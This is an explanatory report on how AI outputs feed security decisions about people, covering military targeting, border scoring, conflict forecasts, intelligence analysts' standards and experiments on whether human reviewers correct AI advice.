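# AI in security decisions: where support for human analysis ends and automated judgement of people begins

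## From an AI output to a decision about a person

Armed forces, police, border agencies and asylum offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast conflicts, sort populations, score travellers, list targets and help decide who gets protection. The agencies usually call these systems decision support, meaning that the software supplies information and a person decides, but the same product can also end up producing automated decisions. Strictly, decision support is AI output that a person weighs with other evidence and can reject before it affects anyone. A decision is automated if the system's output in substance determines the outcome, even if a person formally approves it.

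Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military uses the Maven Smart System, a data platform Palantir built for it, for a variety of tasks, including targeting in the 2026 war with Iran. It also reports that decision-support systems in Russia, China and Israel guide logistics, disinformation and cyber operations. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to the blanket term "AI". They separate systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets, and note that both can make the same mistake with the same inaccuracy. The mistake matters more in a target nomination because of what people do with the output.

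Even so, intelligence products can bring a military close to using force. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system, using signals intelligence and public data, led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The AI's output was about the cargo, but the people on board would have faced the consequences.

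### The steps from data to action

At an invented airport, airlines give booking data to a border agency (collecting). Software puts each booking into a category such as "unusual route" (classifying), gives each passenger a number from 0 to 100 (scoring) and sorts the day's passengers by that number (ranking). It then proposes that officers inspect the top fifty (recommending). An officer chooses whom to stop (deciding), and a colleague takes the passenger aside and opens the luggage (acting).

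Four functions recur when agencies apply such a chain to people. Surveillance is the continuing collection of data about people, their movements and their contacts, and it supplies data for the later steps. Classification assigns a person, group or place to a category such as "suspicious" or "low risk". Threat scoring gives a person a threat score, a number or grade that estimates how dangerous they are or how likely they are to be an enemy or offender. Decisions about access to protection determine whether a person gets asylum, police protection or another safeguard from harm. Profiling is a wider term for automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, so it includes most classification and scoring of individuals.

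Choices about people begin well before the formal decision. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describes border searches that start from passenger records. Algorithms estimate the probability that a traveller belongs to some group of criminals, and police officers pick the probability at which they will check. Before any traveller arrives, that threshold roughly determines how many will face a search. Officers don't check anyone below it, which is harmless if the software is looking for smugglers and the traveller is not one. The consequences are much worse when the output determines who gets protection. A woman whom software wrongly rates as low risk may go home without a police safeguard, and no flag alerts anyone to the error.

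### Where the human approval sits

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Classifying and scoring belong to analysis, while ranking options, recommending and deciding belong to selection.

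Each stage can have its own level of automation. The ten-point scale in the paper runs from no computer assistance to a computer that acts and ignores the human. At level 4, the computer suggests one option. At level 5, it carries out that option if a person approves, and at level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. So an agency can automate acquisition and analysis almost completely, automate most of selection, and still say truthfully that a human approves every action.

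Maven fits this description fairly well. According to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*, the system takes in data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses US satellite imagery and maps. Machine-learning models pick out objects and give each possible target a confidence score. After a target's confirmation, Maven proposes ways to strike it and weapons to use, and puts the possible courses of action in order of preference. A human then orders the strike or seeks further approval. NDTV does not identify who confirms the target, which is what anyone near it would most need to know. It also cites US Central Command's figure of more than 13,000 targets struck in the campaign against Iran, 1,000 of them on the first day.

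The War on the Rocks commentary *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* treats this as a break with earlier weapons technology. A fire-and-forget missile carries out a choice a person has already made. Radar changed how people recognise targets, but they still reached the conclusion themselves, at human speed. The commentary argues that AI reaches the verdict itself, faster than anyone can question it. In the four-stage model, this claim concerns analysis and selection, and it is compatible with a person holding the final approval. Whether that approval amounts to a decision depends on what the person can do in the time before giving it.

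The model doesn't settle that question, because it describes how designers divide up the work. In an exchange with another researcher, Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. For example, from 2017 police officers in Durham, in the north of England, had the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending and left the choice between custody and rehabilitation to the officer. The tool was nominally decision support, but *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the European Union's own institutions, reports that officers frequently followed the recommendation. That evidence consists of observers' accounts rather than counted cases, and officers who often followed the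 recommendation did not necessarily follow it blindly.

Wagner calls the extreme form quasi-automation, in which a human merely rubber-stamps an otherwise fully automated process. The EDPS proposes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and apply oversight as if the system were acting on its own. It offers this as practical guidance and disclaims any legal interpretation, and it does not claim that every recommendation system makes decisions.

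### The arithmetic of a rare threat

An example shows how much depends on the reviewer. Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real threats, using a system that catches 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Real threats | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

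A seller could honestly call this system 99% accurate. Yet of the 10,098 people it flags, 99 are threats, which is about 1%. The other 9,999 are false positives, people flagged wrongly. The result follows from the base rate, the share of the whole population that really has the property the agency is looking for, which here is one in 10,000. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of threats caught and *f* the share of other people wrongly flagged, then the share of flags that are correct is

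*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is 0.0001, the formula gives just under 1% as the share of flags that are correct. In a population where one person in ten is a threat, about 92% of the same software's flags would be correct. To make even half the flags correct in the original population, the developers would have to cut wrongful flags from one in 100 innocent people to about one in 10,100.

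The agency therefore needs people to sort the flags, and the time this takes depends on how thorough each review is. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 10,098 flags takes about 56 hours. At 30 minutes each, which is perhaps enough to open a file and make a telephone call, it takes about 5,050 hours, or roughly three full-time staff for a year. Real reviews can be shorter than either. Wagner cites a figure from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. That figure describes ordinary passport control, and Wagner's doubt that guards get much longer to assess an algorithm's output is his own inference. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness before Canadian parliamentarians spoke of three to five seconds for human checks on automated decisions in general. At that pace, one person could review all 10,098 flags in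 8 to 14 hours.

In human review, a person examines an AI output before anyone acts on it. Agencies often measure this review by the override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from the system's output. In the example, a reviewer who judged every case correctly would override 99% of the flags. If the actual rate were 5%, about 9,500 innocent people would remain under suspicion, even if every override was correct. In the population with one threat in ten, however, a perfect reviewer would override only about 8%, so 5% would look reasonable. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate, which agencies seldom know for rare threats.

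Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, pushes the rate down. Psychologists have tested this directly on reviewers. The example is also more favourable than reality because it spreads the wrongful flags evenly over the population. Wood and colleagues give the case of a system that analyses intercepted speech. If its training has not covered a local dialect, it may mark harmless expressions as suspect, and the false positives then fall on people who speak that dialect.

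### Four questions to put to any system

How directly an AI output affects a person depends on whether it is about a country, a place, a group or that person. A forecast that unrest will rise in some country may change a budget or an embassy's travel advice, and several officials will handle it before it affects anyone in particular. A score attached to a name applies to that person directly. Outputs about places and groups fall in between, and their effect on individuals is easy to misjudge. Officers who go to a street on a map of suspicious streets will stop the people they find there, even though the map names no one, and a category given to a group is applied to its members whether or not it fits them.

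Levels 5 and 6 on the automation scale differ in what happens if the reviewer does nothing. The action goes ahead only at level 6. Formal rules do not always show which default applies in practice. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and turned mismatches into debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS recounts that management set volume targets and many employees processed them without proper review. In practice, a notice went out unless somebody made an effort to stop it. A default of inaction is not always safe either, because it can harm a person who has asked for asylum or police protection.

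Effective review also depends on the reviewer's time, evidence and power. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Even with enough time, a reviewer who sees only a score of 87 can approve or distrust it, but cannot check it. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and "fitting intentions", roughly a real commitment to preventing harm to the people affected.

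Power is the condition that organisations can most easily grant in writing but withhold in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The stakes are higher in a security agency, where an official has more to fear from wrongly clearing a flagged person than from wrongly letting the flag stand.

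A decision about a person needs an accountable human authority, meaning a named official who has the power, time and evidence to decide, who gives reasons, and whom others, including the affected person, can challenge and hold responsible. A system can lack such an authority in two opposite ways. Wagner worries about people who are liable without being in control. The driver of a partly self-driving car, for example, may need 10 seconds to take back basic control and up to 40 to regain it adequately, yet is blamed for the crash. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe "agency laundering", in which those who chose the technology use it to obscure their own moral responsibility and keep others from demanding an account. The same agency can have both problems, blaming a junior reviewer or nobody at all depending on who is asking.

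Formal human involvement can also remove legal protection. Wagner argues that rules written for purely automated decisions do not apply once a person rubber-stamps the output, though European courts have since had to consider when a score itself counts as the decision. A more basic obstacle to challenging a decision is that people often do not know a system has assessed them, as the EDPS notes. A traveller may know only that an officer chose her for a search, and not that there is a score she could dispute.

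## Conflict forecasts and language models for political analysts

A conflict forecast estimates how much violence a country or an area will see over the coming months. It doesn't score individuals, and political analysts can weigh it against embassy reporting, news and their own knowledge before anyone acts on it. Few uses of AI in security work fit the definition of decision support so well, at least while the forecasts are about places and officials have time to disagree with them.

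### What the forecasts cover

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS, earlier written ViEWS). Rival modellers treat it as the benchmark to beat, as in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025). According to PRIO, VIEWS predicts each month how many people will die in state-based conflict 1 to 36 months ahead, and the probability that deaths will pass certain thresholds. It makes these predictions for countries worldwide and for grid cells of about 55 by 55 kilometres, which have covered only Africa and the Middle East.

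Hegre (2023), in *Building and improving VIEWS, a political violence early-warning system*, defines "state-based" conflict narrowly, as armed force between two parties over government or territory, where at least one party is a state's government and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. Fighting between two ethnic militias without the government falls outside the count, so it can occur even when a forecast of zero is correct.

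The Uppsala Conflict Data Program supplies the record of past deaths, with provisional figures monthly and final ones yearly. The system combines predictions from a set of sub-models, called an ensemble, to produce the forecast. Each sub-model has its own algorithm and input variables, according to the VIEWS code documentation. For 2026, the ensemble forecast about 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Palestine/Israel and 4,300 in Sudan, according to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026*.

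In a report on the Sahel, ViEWS (2022) presented its forecasting system as a complement to qualitative expert assessments. Governments and United Nations bodies seem to use it that way. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that such organisations include the forecasts in dashboards for decision-makers, sometimes to help prevent escalation and "more realistically" to soften its consequences. Germany's foreign ministry helped pay for the challenge, a contest among forecasting models, and a member of the ministry's early-warning team sat on the scoring committee.

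ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, runs the Conflict Alert System (CAST), which predicts events instead of deaths. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes weekly forecasts of battles, explosions and violence against civilians, by province and country, for the next six four-week periods. Its inputs include recent violence, spillover from neighbouring provinces, peace agreements, population and infant mortality. The range around each forecast is based on the size of the model's past errors in that place. CAST also counts fights between non-state groups, which VIEWS's main target leaves out. Some of its inputs record which kinds of armed group fought each other, including ethnic and religious militias, but the output is a number of events in a province.

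### How good the forecasts are

Most places are peaceful in most months, which makes these forecasts hard to judge. In the data that Hegre and colleagues describe, 87% of monthly country figures and 99% of monthly cell figures are zero. A model that always predicts zero will therefore usually be right but give no warning of conflict. A single best guess can also hide a risk that a ministry would want to plan for. A 1% chance of 120 deaths, for example, averages out to 1.2 deaths, which looks like a minor incident.

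The organisers of the challenge therefore asked for probability distributions, and ranked them mainly by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that at most *x* people will die, and *y* is the number who actually die, then

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*,

where the bracketed term is 0 below the true number and 1 from there upwards. A lower score is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. Hegre and colleagues illustrate it with two forecasts and two possible outcomes.

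| Forecast | Score if nobody dies | Score if 101 people die | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of 0 deaths, 10% of 101 | 1.01 | 81.81 | 41.41 |
| 50% chance of 0 deaths, 50% of 120 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The first forecast scores very well in peace and badly in war. When 101 people die, it has put 90% of the probability on zero, and that error of 0.9 applies over the whole distance from 0 to 101, giving a penalty of 0.9² × 101 = 81.81. The second forecast is vaguer but scores better on average, because this one large error raises the first forecast's average penalty so much.

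A score is meaningful only when compared with that of a simple rule, or baseline. The organisers scored several baselines for the years 2018 to 2023. For the rule that always predicts zero deaths, the CRPS equals the average number of deaths.

| Baseline | Countries, mean CRPS | Grid cells, mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 56.84 | 0.45 |
| Repeat the last observed month | 158.16 | 2.15 |
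| Use the past 12 months in the same place | 49.36 | 0.51 |
| Use the past 12 months in the cell and its neighbours | not applicable | 0.45 |
| Draw random months from the past 20 years | 56.17 | 0.45 |

For countries, a forecast based on the previous year's record scores about 13% better than one that always predicts zero. Repeating the last month's level does much worse, mostly because the forecast for 2023 carried forward the level from October 2022, during a year of heavy fighting in Ethiopia and Ukraine. A few wars dominate these averages. For grid cells, no baseline clearly beats zero on the main score. One baseline adds neighbouring cells, and *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes it as 108 draws for each cell (nine cells times 12 months). It does slightly better on the two secondary scores.

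More elaborate models have had trouble outperforming rules like these. In an earlier VIEWS contest to predict changes in the number of deaths, a rule that always predicted no change beat most of the entries on common measures. Hegre and colleagues report that even very sophisticated models tend to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places, where a warning would be most useful. The baseline scores do not measure the performance of VIEWS's own ensemble, and the organisers deferred scoring the newer entries on real future months (July 2024 to June 2025) to a second article.

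*The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares the VIEWS ensemble's forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023 with what happened. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 cells, but only seven cells reached that level, so at least 12 of the 19 were false alarms. The paper's own model, ShapeFinder, predicted eight such cells. The VIEWS map resembled a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. This is a single example, chosen by researchers presenting a rival model, but it fits the broader finding that the forecasts are better at locating continuing wars than new ones. They are good enough to help an official decide which region deserves a closer look, but much too coarse for any judgement about the people who live there.

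### What an analyst has to add

US intelligence agencies have rules for turning material of this kind into an assessment. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, sets them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*. The directive does not mention AI, but it applies to every analytic product, whatever tools the analyst used.

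In a hypothetical example, an analyst covers a district of 400,000 people. A forecasting system gives a 30% chance that fighting there will kill more than 25 people in the next three months, up from 5% a season earlier. A language model has summarized 200 news reports and social media posts in one page, which includes the sentence "Militia of group X is preparing attacks."

The directive requires the analyst to describe the quality and credibility of her sources and methods. For the forecast, she has to explain which system produced it, what kind of violence it counts, how old its data are and how well the system has predicted outbreaks. The summary is harder to document because a language model is not a source. She has to open the reports behind the sentence about the militia, and she may find that 40 of them repeat one police statement.

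She must also express uncertainty in fixed terms. The directive defines "unlikely" as 20 to 45% and "likely" as 55 to 80%. Her 30% is therefore "unlikely", which is accurate but could easily falsely reassure a minister who reads nothing else. Another standard requires analysts to explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones, so she must also report the sixfold rise, which is more important here. She must state her confidence separately, never in the same sentence as a likelihood. The forecast's 30% is only a likelihood. She has to judge for herself how far to trust it, and fluent prose in the summary is not evidence either way.

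The analyst has to keep evidence, assumptions and judgements apart in her text, and where an argument depends on an assumption, she must explain what follows if it is wrong. The forecast, for example, depends on the assumption that patterns from past conflicts still hold. The summary may have merged "villagers fear an attack" with "the militia is preparing one", so she has to go back to the original reports to separate the two claims. She also has to assess plausible alternatives: government troops may be about to move in, a land dispute may be turning violent, or the forecast may have risen only because of fighting in a neighbouring district. A language model can list such hypotheses quickly, but she still has to weigh them and identify what would change her mind.

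Analysts should include personal information only where it serves a specific analytic purpose, and they should have procedures to find and correct errors in it. The 200 posts probably contain hundreds of names, and analysts need hardly any of them to assess the risk in the district.

She can do all this if she has a day or two, which monthly forecasts that look months ahead normally allow. She could not do it if her managers used the summariser to give her 50 districts instead of five. The directive requires agencies to train analysts every year and review their products, but these requirements do not show how well analysts follow its rules under pressure.

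### What the agencies have disclosed about language models

Intelligence agencies have publicly described what they use AI for more often than what it has achieved. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6, the US and British foreign intelligence services, wrote that their agencies used AI for work "from summarisation to ideation" and for finding key information in large volumes of data. The campaign group Privacy International cites their statement in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study published on 3 November 2026. The study also points to large US spending on chips and data centres for AI, which a press report linked to the spy agencies in May 2026. Some AI companies expressly permit foreign intelligence analysis.

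The chiefs' statement gives no error rate for summaries, and a published figure would be hard to interpret. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), a paper on language models that forecast events, gives the main reasons. Developers estimate a model's knowledge cut-off from the dates of its training data, but those estimates may be wrong, and later training may add newer facts. A model tested on a past war may therefore have been trained on accounts of how it ended. Developers also have a financial incentive to exaggerate their scores. The benchmark avoids overlap with the training data by adding questions every day about events that have not happened yet. An agency could do the same with its own questions, but a good forecasting score would not show that the model summarises an intercepted conversation faithfully.

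The agencies' first argument for AI is the volume of information they handle. *Pioneering a New National Security*, published in 2021 by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, describes AI as software that can learn to solve problems at a scale and speed impossible for humans. The argument is a good one, and Directive 203 supports it, since analysts are supposed to use all relevant information and deliver on time, and nobody can read everything. An analyst who ignores 190 of the 200 reports because she has no software to summarise them may serve the minister worse than one who checks a machine's summary.

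The other argument is competition with hostile states. In a speech in May 2026, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, spoke of a "narrowing window" for Britain and its allies to stay ahead of countries such as China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UK Cyberspying Chief Calls AI 'an Unstoppable Force' and Warns About Russia* (2026). She was describing the use of AI in a planned national cyber defence, which is not political analysis and concerns attacks on networks more than judgements about people.

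GCHQ also commissioned a study of AI from Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank. They consulted agencies, police, companies, academics and civil society, and recommended AI for cyber defence, audio and video analysis, and administrative work. According to City AM's *British spies urged to use artificial intelligence to fight security threats*, they also concluded that AI was unlikely to predict threats from potential criminals or terrorists and could not replace human judgement. The study predates today's language models, so its conclusions about the technology may be out of date. Finding rare offenders in a large population is still difficult, however, because the difficulty comes from the low base rate.

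### Where public data leads to individuals

Privacy International is concerned that the analysis goes beyond summaries. Its study lists four other things the tools can "likely" do: analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movement, and identify intelligence targets. These uses differ in how closely they focus on individuals. Sentiment can be measured for a whole region, as in an opinion poll. Mapping relationships requires data on individual people or accounts, tracking movement means following a person or something they carry, and identifying a target produces a name. An agency could do all four with the same collection of public posts.

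It is less certain how much of this work British agencies do. Because the agencies operate in secret, the group relied on leaked documents, procurement notices, policy papers and public statements. Some of what it presents is on record: the two chiefs' statement, a press report that the government contracted Amazon Web Services in 2021 to host intelligence data, and the government's July 2025 allocation of £330 million over four years to its National Security Strategic Investment Fund. But the contract only shows where data is stored, and the allocation shows an intention to invest in technology that "may" include AI, so neither reveals which analyses the agencies run.

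The list of four capabilities is an inference from such material. The study hedges it in the key findings, with "appear" and "can likely", but the main text states as fact that agencies analyse data for these purposes. The inference is plausible because software for all four tasks exists and the agencies have the data and the motive. The study describes its claim that most agencies worldwide use AI with few guardrails as a suspicion. Its most concrete example about individuals comes from the United States, where the government reportedly used AI in early 2025 to review the social media accounts of student visa holders, under the label "Catch and Revoke".

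The evidence is stronger that the data covers people whom nobody suspects. The Intercept (2016) reported on British documents about bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of records on many people. A Privacy International lawyer said that British spy agencies themselves admitted most of the data concerned people who were neither a threat to national security nor suspected of a crime. *UK spy agencies propose weakening safeguards that limit AI training* (Davies and Defer, 2023) reports that by 2023 the agencies were lobbying to relax safeguards they called "burdensome" so that they could train AI on such data more freely. Training a model on a person's records does not amount to judging that person, but it leaves an agency with both the records and a tool that can search them.

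### From sending mediators to listing names

The analyst reports that serious fighting in the invented district is unlikely but much more probable than before, and that the claim about group X rests on one police statement. The foreign ministry sends three mediators. An official has to decide on any action, and a named official signs the travel order. If the forecast was a false alarm, the ministry has wasted some money and a few weeks. The more serious risk is that nobody acts on a correct warning. The mediators also improve on the forecast, because they talk to people on all sides and can report that the trouble is really about a well.

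Then the interior ministry obtains the same report, with the forecast and its accuracy unchanged. Past fighting involved a militia from group X, so an official has staff use the population register to list the group's 60,000 adults, then gives the list to police for identity checks and questioning.

Suppose that if fighting breaks out, 300 people will take part, all from group X. That is 0.5% of the 60,000 people on the list. Since the chance of fighting is 30%, the probability that a given person on the list will take part is 0.15%, or about one in 670. Better forecasting would hardly help. Even if fighting were certain, 59,700 people on the list would take no part in it, and the forecast would not show which ones.

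When the official uses ethnicity to link a dangerous place to particular people, a forecast about a district becomes a classification of persons. That classification comes from the official's assumption, not from the model. Police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, have applied this sort of classification to a whole population. The identity checks that follow do the visible harm, but officials have already judged people by putting them on the list.

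An order for extra patrols in the district makes no claim about any resident, although the patrols, like officers sent to a suspicious street, will stop people whom no output names. One could therefore put the change earlier, when any security force receives the forecast, but an officer on patrol still needs some other reason to stop someone. People on the list are checked because their names are on it. If investigators had evidence that 12 named men were buying weapons, checks on those men would rest on that evidence instead, and the forecast would add almost nothing to it.

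Applying Directive 203 to the list would quickly expose the problem. The list's author would have to state the assumption that membership of group X indicates involvement, explain what follows if it is false, and justify 60,000 names by a specific analytic purpose. But the directive binds US intelligence analysts and does not apply to purely law enforcement information. Where the rules for analysts and police are divided in a similar way, police could compile and circulate the list without the sources, probabilities and alternatives that the analyst had to set out when the question was only whether to send mediators.

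## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct AI advice

Most rules on AI in security work rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes before they harm anyone. Automation bias can lead reviewers to accept wrong advice, while algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when the evidence favours it, can lead them to discard correct advice. Both errors can be fatal. Two accidents involving the Patriot air-defence missile killed three people in 2003. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces them partly to failures in automatic tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of using the automatic settings by default. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly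 identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public. The researchers drew the public sample from a 2022 survey in nine countries, selecting people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

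Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which the aircraft were partly hidden and the time limit was 10 or 7 seconds. After participants answered, a "team member", either an AI or a human analyst, usually offered an identification, which the researchers made right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep their first answer or change it.

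The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. For only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public in a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

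Algorithm aversion was almost the same in both groups, with cadets failing to follow correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures are harder to trust. The paper's trial counts roughly equal the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that people who already had the right answer, and kept it when the AI agreed, were counted as rejecting the advice. The researchers also say that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer. The finding about wrong advice is more reliable. Cadets were better at the task in practice (77% correct, against 52%), so they probably had more right answers that wrong advice could spoil, yet wrong advice misled them less often.

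It is uncertain why the cadets did better. They switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was still in training (4.6%), while the public switched at nearly the same rate for both (11.7% and 11.4%). The researchers think military education helped, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public had answered three years earlier, when AI tools were less common. The cadets were also doing a classroom exercise with no lives at stake.

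The experiment probably overstates how well reviewers would perform at work. Everyone committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a border officer may see the system's flag before looking at the traveller. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss a threat because the system raised no alarm.

The public sample came from the experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, which used the same task with about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each country. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. The researchers read this as overconfidence among people who know a little. But the rate includes changes that made answers better as well as worse, so it measures reliance on the AI, not error. The figure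 for the best informed also rests on few people, because only 25 of 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The West Point results count against Horowitz and Kahn's argument that the public could stand in for the junior military personnel who do this kind of task.

### Advice that reviewers already believe

Officials may also follow advice because it agrees with what they already think. Selten (2021), in *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms*, gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock algorithm on which area to close off after a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing. The advice sometimes matched the officers' professional judgement and sometimes contradicted it. Selten found no automation bias but found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits existing beliefs and neglect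 the rest. Explaining the advice made little difference. The study was a master's thesis with a small sample, which could easily miss a modest automation bias, and it tested decisions about where to put a cordon rather than judgements about people.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose work Selten builds on, showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance together with evidence that contradicted it. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, and it also occurred with human advice. The effect did not appear when they repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, soon after a national scandal over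 a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. Officials may have been unusually alert to discrimination then.

With selective adherence, human review could reduce the number of errors but distribute them less fairly. Suppose a system wrongly flags 50 people from a minority and 50 others, and a reviewer clears 20 of the minority members and 40 of the others. Wrong flags fall from 100 to 40, but the minority's share of them rises from 50% to 75%.

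Court records suggest that real officials also treat groups differently when they depart from a score. Albright found that Kentucky judges making bail decisions overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). The review *Man and machine* (2026) reports that Stevenson and Doleac found that race, age, marital status and employment predicted when judges deviated from algorithmic advice in sentencing. These patterns do not prove that stereotypes caused the deviations, since judges also see evidence that the records leave out.

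A 2025 experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory AI advice. As the EDPS summarises it, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. Some received no AI advice, while others received it from a system designed to reduce bias or from one without that correction. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness. A security agency has different interests from a bank, but its reviewers also know which kind of mistake their managers fear more.

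### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, the county gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, the report received a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A technical fault fed wrong data into some calculations, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

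Staff investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label, but 57% of those given it by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The researchers found clear correction of inflated scores only in the highest bracket. This is less encouraging for security work, where an inflated score makes a harmless person a suspect.

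The evidence comes from trained staff handling real cases rather than from a laboratory experiment. However, it is retrospective, and a "wrong" score means one that differed from what the model would have produced with correct data. Even with correct data, the model could be wrong about a family, so investigating after a "wrong" score was not necessarily a mistake.

### Green's objection and the conditions for a reply

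The American researcher Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that such policies rest on the untested assumption that people can do the oversight required of them. The evidence suggests that they often can't. The promise of human review also does harm by making a flawed system look acceptable without correcting it. An agency can then adopt software that it could not otherwise defend and blame the reviewer if something goes wrong.

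IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, fits this argument. The EDPS recounts that Watson's providers relied on doctors to catch unsafe recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge them. The EDPS also points out that review can come too late to prevent harm, as when police arrest someone on a system's advice and then release them. It recommends public evaluation and approval before an agency deploys a system. Green similarly wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

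According to *Man and machine*, people in an experiment by Green and Chen who received algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. If accuracy were all that mattered, this would be a reason to remove the reviewer. But Green objects to systems that no agency should be using, and more accurate predictions may not justify using them.

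Defenders of human review can argue that it works under the right conditions, and their best evidence is Allegheny County. De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the staff's direct access to the call and the underlying records, their time to consult them, and their experience judging cases before the score existed. Staff could also disagree with the system if a supervisor approved. Because all of these conditions were present together, the study cannot show which mattered.

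Other experiments varied some of these conditions separately, with mixed results for explanations given by the system. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate. It also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to get it right. An explanation usually draws on the same data as the score, so it can repeat the same mistake. The hotline staff could check the score against their separate view of the records.

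Evidence on the effect of review time is weaker. In the experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, participants switched their answers about three percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with better-hidden aircraft. Results from people who spent seconds on a picture are also difficult to extrapolate to reviewers who spend minutes on a file, or to the seconds-long reviews that some disputed reports describe in Gaza.

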